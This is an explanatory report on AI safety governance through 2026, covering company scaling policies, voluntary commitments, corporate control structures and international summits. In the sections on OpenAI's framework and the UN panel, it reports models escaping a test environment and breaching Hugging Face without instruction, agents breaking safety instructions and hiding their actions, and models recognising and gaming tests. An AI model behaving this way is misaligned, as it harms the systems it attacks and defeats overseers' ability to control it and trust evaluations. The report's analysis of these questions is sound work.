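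Some of the forecasters and researchers Campos consulted put the annual chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1%, and as high as 5%. Anthropic has offered a model under ASL-3 protections since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but this is little evidence for or against their estimates, because even at 5% a year, the chance of surviving eighteen months is 0.95^1.5, or about 93%.

### The case that a framework can bind

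A promise binds a company if it leads the company to do something burdensome that it would otherwise have avoided. Publishing a document takes little effort, and a company might adopt some safeguards anyway because its customers want them. Outsiders can often see how burdensome a safeguard was, but they rarely know what the company would have done without the promise.

The best example of a binding promise came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* (2025) says the company had not determined that the model needed them. It added them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It installed classifiers that check users' prompts and the model's answers. The classifiers required extra computing power and sometimes blocked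 harmless questions.

Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, these limits make copying them slow, which gives more time to notice a theft. For example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take nearly twelve days to copy at one megabyte per second.

The evidence that Anthropic would not have done all this anyway comes from Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to jailbreak without something very much like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and staff had to deal with customers who wanted exemptions. Karnofsky is uncertain whether the result was worth the effort.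 He has a financial interest in Anthropic and helped invent these policies, but his account is specific and also describes their failures.

At least one framework, Anthropic's, has constrained the company that wrote it to some extent. But Anthropic described the burden as reasonable, and the policy never forced it to hold back a model for long.

### Edits close to the line

Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. The standard had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all "sophisticated insiders", a change that Anthropic called minor. Critics worried that the term might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that the company might have been unable to meet the old standard. No public evidence shows that it was in breach. A late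 change can be honest, since a company may learn the most about a danger as it gets close, but outsiders had little time to judge this one before ASL-3 took effect.

Anthropic had already dropped another promise by then. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, a commitment Christiano had singled out as one of the policy's most valuable parts. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4. That policy said which capabilities would require going beyond ASL-3, but it left the safeguards for ASL-4 mostly unspecified. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

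The 2024 revision also addressed smaller lapses that Anthropic had found and disclosed itself. For example, Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by extending the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

### Version 3 and the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with much narrower promises. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says when it would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

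| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | Pause if the required safeguards are missing | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Pause if the required safeguards are missing | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
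| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause if the required safeguards are missing, unless Anthropic revises the policy | No promise to delay |

The last situation is what worries people most about a race, and Version 3.0 no longer makes the promise there. Instead, it separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic later went further, as Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

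Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The tests had also proved less decisive than Anthropic hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a large laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. At its higher levels, the old policy seemed to require protection against the best state hackers, which a RAND report described as "currently not possible".

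Karnofsky adds that the old rules gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was below a threshold, because any other answer could have forced the company to stop. He thinks honest risk reports are easier to write without that pressure. He also expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, that early proposals for such policies had included escape clauses, and that he had seen few details of who had promised what. He also said he wished the original policy had not given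 such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

Under METR's version of the escape clause, however, a company that used it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never had to do so, because it rewrote its policy before it believed it had reached that point.

The critics also disputed the argument about competition. One commenter argued that a company that keeps pace with a reckless rival is no longer being cautious, whatever it says about its intentions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Even Hubinger said in the discussion that people should now put less faith in his 2023 plan, because it depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he considered extremely unlikely.

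Campos, however, got part of what he had asked for. The new policy states that it is voluntary and that one company can't keep the risk low alone, and it lists what the industry as a whole would have to do.

On 30 November, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model. Both steps are costly, so they are evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to slow down in late 2026. But they aren't evidence that a framework made the leaders do it, because Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as voluntary, and the policy had said since April that the company could pause whenever it saw fit.

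### OpenAI's exit clause and its "critical" line

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own version of the white knight clause, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. It has not publicly invoked the clause.

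After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, several outside safety experts thought OpenAI might have crossed the highest threshold in its own safety framework, according to Nolan. Nolan also notes that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that any model reached it.

Under the April 2025 wording, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

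The breach does not show that the models met the more demanding test, which concerns many systems. The models found one previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face. They come closer to meeting the other test, because nobody had told them to attack the company. It is debatable whether the method was new and whether Hugging Face, which contained the attack by itself, was well defended.

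OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a real sacrifice, but a much smaller one than halting development. The company released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing its part in the breach. If the breach met the threshold, OpenAI broke its promise. The public evidence doesn't establish whether it did, and the framework gives no outsider the authority to decide.

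### Reports that came late

Developers have also broken or only partly kept promises that were much easier to keep. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report the following month.

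Google could say that its early release was experimental, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. But a report costs very little compared with training a model. If companies sometimes miss deadlines for reports, people have reason to doubt that they would stop training because a voluntary policy required it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, before any company had a scaling policy, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits.

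Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had shown they kept these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each, for 480 scores. They counted only material that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. A company got a point if that material showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

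| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all companies | 53% |
| Highest, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest, Apple | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The average across all 16 was 17%, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest overall scores, all at least 60%.

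The study measures disclosure better than behaviour. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. Some of the low scorers mostly do not build their own models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights hardly applied to them. A high score does not show that a commitment changed anything, because the company may already have been doing what it promised. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments when the companies made them.

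### The Seoul promises

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were closer to a scaling policy. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later reached 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in them the level at which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

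By METR's count, twelve companies, or 60% of the eventual signatories, had published frontier safety policies by the spring of 2025. That is a decent result for a voluntary promise, but the policies varied in quality. xAI's was a draft that covered only future models. The company said it would finish a full version within three months, missed that May deadline, and published one in August.

Anthropic published its framework on time, but version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Seoul promise. The company now says it can't commit to following its industry-wide safety recommendations unilaterally, whereas the Seoul promise to stop did not depend on what competitors do.

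### Verdicts on frameworks and promises

Hubinger's plan can be tested as a prediction that, by December 2026, most leading developers would have safety frameworks and governments would require developers to stop when safeguards were missing. That prediction was partly correct, since the frameworks spread and California and the EU now have laws based on similar ideas. But California's law lets developers choose what to promise, and the EU's code of practice, under which signatories commit to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, is optional.

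Campos's warning can be tested as a prediction that at least one leading developer would weaken its promise to stop before keeping it required much sacrifice. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy bore this out. Events did not bear out a stronger claim, that frameworks would never make a company sacrifice anything significant. Anthropic's classifiers were expensive enough to annoy its customers, and they seem to have existed largely because of the policy.

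The prediction that companies would keep their voluntary commitments was partly correct for both the White House and Seoul commitments. The test was whether all the signatories had publicly shown that they did what they promised by the deadline or the end of the study. Whether a commitment ever made a company stop developing a model it wanted to build is undecided for the industry as a whole. No company has publicly said that a framework forced it to stop, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether OpenAI's framework should have forced it to.

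## Company structures meant to protect a safety mission

A company that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Some AI founders had tried to guard against commercial pressure by changing who controls the company. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, so leaders who want to give up profit for safety have to answer to stockholders.

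### Four ways to hold investors off

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investment. Investors could not remove the board. The company advised them in its operating agreement to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". In June 2023 Sam Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important.

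OpenAI also capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. The cap was meant to prevent a few investors from collecting most of the wealth that AGI might create. It did much less to reduce commercial pressure in the meantime, because the chance of a hundredfold return was still a strong reason to hurry.

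Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors more room to refuse a high takeover offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have violated the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

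But directors do not have to use their freedom to consider the public. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, members of the public cannot sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Only stockholders can, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the legal form permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it.

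Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors at first and a majority within four years. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said the trust could, for example, ensure that leaders had reason to check models for catastrophic risks instead of putting "being the first to market above all other objectives".

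| Device, as first designed | Who could dismiss whom | Who could change the rules | Money that depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | The board could dismiss the chief executive; investors could not dismiss the board | The board, under the eye of state attorneys general | Investors' stakes and employees' shares |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Nobody | OpenAI, by agreement with investors | Everything above the cap |
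| Public benefit status in Delaware | Stockholders can dismiss directors | By default, a majority of voting stock | Any profit that directors give up for the public purpose |
| Anthropic's trust | The trust could dismiss the directors it had elected | Trustees with the board or stockholders, or large stockholder supermajorities alone | Stockholders' returns, if directors put safety first |

### Five days in November

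On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its main power and fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed its right to do so. Investors had no vote, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had other kinds of leverage. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and would probably collapse if Altman stayed away. Money alone can't explain the letter, though. Some surely signed out of loyalty or fear for their jobs, and Ilya Sutskever signed after voting as a director to fire Altman.

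The board still had the legal power to refuse. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. But destroying OpenAI would not have reduced AI research if its staff had continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

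The episode is a better test of the board's power than of its concern for safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that there had been a breakdown in trust and that worries about product safety had not caused the firing. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the two explanations overlap. The board had neither a clear safety emergency to point to nor a public explanation ready, and it might have kept more of the staff if it had had both.

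### What the attorneys general got

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would get shares instead. Investors could cut a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish a restructuring by the end of 2025.

OpenAI had to satisfy state attorneys general as well as stockholders. A charity's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can go to court to enforce that. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object to its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees and charities lobbied them to keep the nonprofit in charge. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the plan.

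The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. It abolished the profit cap and divided the new company as follows.

| Owner at closing | Share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | About 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% |

In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

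- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes in governance.

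The condition on safety decisions goes beyond ordinary public benefit status, which only requires directors to balance interests. Overlap between the two boards weakens these powers. At closing, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so directors would mostly have been dismissing themselves. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, who do not sit on the company's board. The committee already had the power to halt releases in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the system card reported malicious actions in tests.

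The agreement may also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell stock at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask for changes.

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, went to court to stop the change, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise to work as a charity. In February 2025 he also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's controlling interest, which the board rejected. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict dealt with Musk's own claims, so it does not show that a 26% stake was fair compensation for a charity that had held full control and a right to everything above the cap.

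### A trust with a majority, most of the time

Anthropic's trust took longer than OpenAI's board to acquire real power. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. That was more than a year before the company's deadline.

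The trust appointees' majority lasted about a month. In May, Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and the trust had still not filled the seat in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the LessWrong user loops (2026). Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so during those months he could have won a vote in which every trust appointee opposed him.

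A more basic doubt was whether stockholders could get rid of the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so that the company could fix the arrangement if the experiment failed, but it did not publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Later, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in October 2026.

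Reports also differ on what the trust can do beyond choosing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says it can block major decisions. The charter read by loops required only advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to act through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

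### What the stock offering changed

Anthropic's first public stock offering closed on 20 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Including a private sale to suppliers and partners, the company expects to keep about $117 billion.

The new stockholders got little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Selling more stock does not dilute that vote. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

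Outside investors can't dismiss Amodei, but the trust's directors can if all four agree. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get their own class of stock for votes on certain limited matters. If this reading is right, Anthropic's charter formally allows something close to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and the chief executive defeated the board. An open vote would be more orderly than a threat to resign, but it would give the trust little protection in a dispute with the people it is supposed to oversee.

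Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors after notifying a board committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would require independent directors on the committee if Anthropic had ordinary ownership, but exempts it because the trust controls its board, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The first trustees included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, both known for work on AI risk, who left within a year. Anthropic later announced that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

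Voting rules also don't reduce what a company owes. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The offering raised enough to cover about 13% of the total. Suppliers without votes have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent, though Zinner found no evidence that they had used these terms to pressure the company. A long pause would cut revenue while those payments continued.

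Even so, Anthropic announced its training delay and release pause only ten days after the offering closed, and investors who disliked these steps could not vote them down. This is some evidence that the founders' control works as they said it would. But Amodei made the decision, so the episode does not show what the trust would do if he wanted to go faster.

### DeepMind and xAI

After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, so that a single corporation would not control powerful AI. They could only ask for these changes, because Google owned the company and paid for its research. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

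Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. By that May, Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. No regulator had to approve the change, and the public heard about it more than a year later.

### Failure, or a better bargain?

If these structures were meant to let someone stop a company against its leaders' wishes, there is a strong case that they failed. OpenAI's board tried to do this and failed, DeepMind's founders never got the structure they wanted, and xAI dropped the one it had.

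Defenders of these structures can reply that an ordinary company would have conceded much less. No attorney general could have made Google give a charity the right to appoint its directors, or told Meta's board to ignore stockholders when deciding about safety. The best evidence for this reply is the change in OpenAI's plan between December 2024 and May 2025. The company wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but kept it after talking to the attorneys general. Still, the Foundation already had much of what the final deal gave it, and it lost the cap on investors' returns. The structure made the nonprofit harder to discard, mainly because public officials could enforce charity law, whereas xAI's benefit status had no such outside enforcer.

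Altman's remark about the board can be read as a prediction that a board with a safety mission could dismiss a chief executive and make the dismissal last despite opposition from staff and investors. That prediction failed in the only major test. If the prediction is only that the board had the legal power to dismiss him, it held for a few days.

Critics predicted, in effect, that by December 2026 the companies that adopted these structures would have abandoned them once enough money was at stake. They were partly right. OpenAI gave up its profit cap and xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, but OpenAI's Foundation still appoints the company's directors and Anthropic's trust still has the right to elect most of its board. It is unclear whether the trust would stop Anthropic's leaders from doing something dangerous, because there is no publicly known case of it overruling them.

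## International summits and agreements

A company's charter binds only that company, and even the EU's rules stop applying to a developer that leaves the European market. Rules that cover every frontier developer would need an agreement among governments. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted later summits.

### Hopes and doubts in 2023 and 2024

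In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers signed an open letter calling for an AI treaty. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the more modest proposal of an AI equivalent of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science. Rishi Sunak closed the summit by saying that its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity".

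More than 100 civil society groups told Sunak that the companies building frontier AI were shaping the rules for it at a closed event. In October 2023, the State of AI Report predicted limited progress beyond voluntary commitments over the next year, the only one of these predictions with a deadline. By April 2024, Reuters was reporting that the Seoul summit would have a lower turnout and that attention was moving to problems such as copyright and energy use.

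### Four summits

| Summit | Signatories | Notable refusals | Promise on catastrophic risk | Later delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None on the declaration; China did not join a separate agreement on testing | Identify shared risks together, including "catastrophic" harm from frontier models | More summits and a regular scientific report |
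| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration; 27 and the EU for the ministers' statement | China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign | Work on shared thresholds for severe risk, for discussion before the Paris summit | Company safety frameworks and a network of institutes, but no shared government thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The US and Britain | No new one | Investment and a foundation for public-interest AI |
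| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | No major AI power | No new one | Voluntary projects to share tools and examples; the next summit is due in Geneva in 2027 |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but the promises about catastrophic risk were dropped. The risk thresholds discussed at Seoul were the closest the summits came to a common rule, but governments did not agree on them. If they had, developers in California and Beijing would have faced the same definition of an intolerable risk.

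### From safety to investment and access

The hosts renamed the AI Safety Summit the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In Paris, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

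Commerce explains only part of the change. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and their governments worry more about being left out. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Summits that invite more governments will therefore tend to spend more time on access to computing power, data and training.

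The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for different stated reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Britain thus found the text too weak, but a stronger one might have contained the kind of rules Vance opposed. Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, which the British government denied.

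The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later, although Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had just told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The government could hold that position and still sign because the declaration relied on voluntary measures.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting product of the Bletchley summit is the *International AI Safety Report*, a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments at the summit requested and Bengio has chaired ever since. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. It had more than 30 writers and guidance from over 100 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Britain's AISI helps run the secretariat.

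Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the AI report's advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to publish. This makes the report faster to produce and harder for a government to weaken, but it also means that no government has formally accepted the findings. The report lists China among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States, which nominated an expert for the first edition. Many of the writers and reviewers still work in the United States.

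Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management measures remained voluntary. They also warned that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. AISI encountered this problem seven months later when it tested GPT-6 Astra. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called global risk management frameworks "still immature". The summit that India hosted soon afterwards did little to develop them.

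### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel covers only non-military AI. It does not recommend policies, because its co-chairs think recommendations would politicise the evidence.

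The panel's preliminary report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), came out in July. It calls the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI "embryonic" and says most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time policymakers have the evidence they need. Bengio's other report uses the same term.

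Yearly reports are badly suited to that dilemma. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, agents can complete tasks about 3.3 to 8 times as long by the time the next report appears.

The panel therefore also writes shorter briefs, and the first examined the Hugging Face breach two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. More worryingly, the panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe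 loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents now or later.

Governments are supposed to discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 UN member states could take part in the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, and the United States sent a working-level official. The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue has no mandate beyond that session, although the panel has a three-year remit. The panel may therefore still be producing evidence after the dialogue that was meant to use it has ended.

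### The revival of November 2026

In July, participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. They were right about binding agreements, but the summer's incidents had put safety back on the agenda. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and the Security Council held a meeting on AI. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's main week, up from three in 2017. Most of that increase may have come well before 2026, so it is weak evidence of the incidents' effect.

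Three international proposals followed within three weeks in November, all of them outside the original summit series.

**The Paris Call.** Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. The second list added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and left out the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

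The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which is relevant to the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. All signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country with no binding standards. They agreed that rapid alerts about incidents were essential, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

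The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and it contains no shared limits on risk. The absences matter because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN panel, which leaves the nine signatory governments with at most 10% between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, which extends the declaration's reach beyond that share, but only for as long as those companies choose to keep their promises.

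On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). Participants also called for shared regional pools of AI chips, which gave poorer countries a reason to support a safety agenda that might otherwise look like a rich-country concern.

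Guterres had explained in September that he wanted more than company promises because voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to do almost all the work of meeting Guterres's deadline.

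**The Manchester Compact.** On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an agreement on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
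- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

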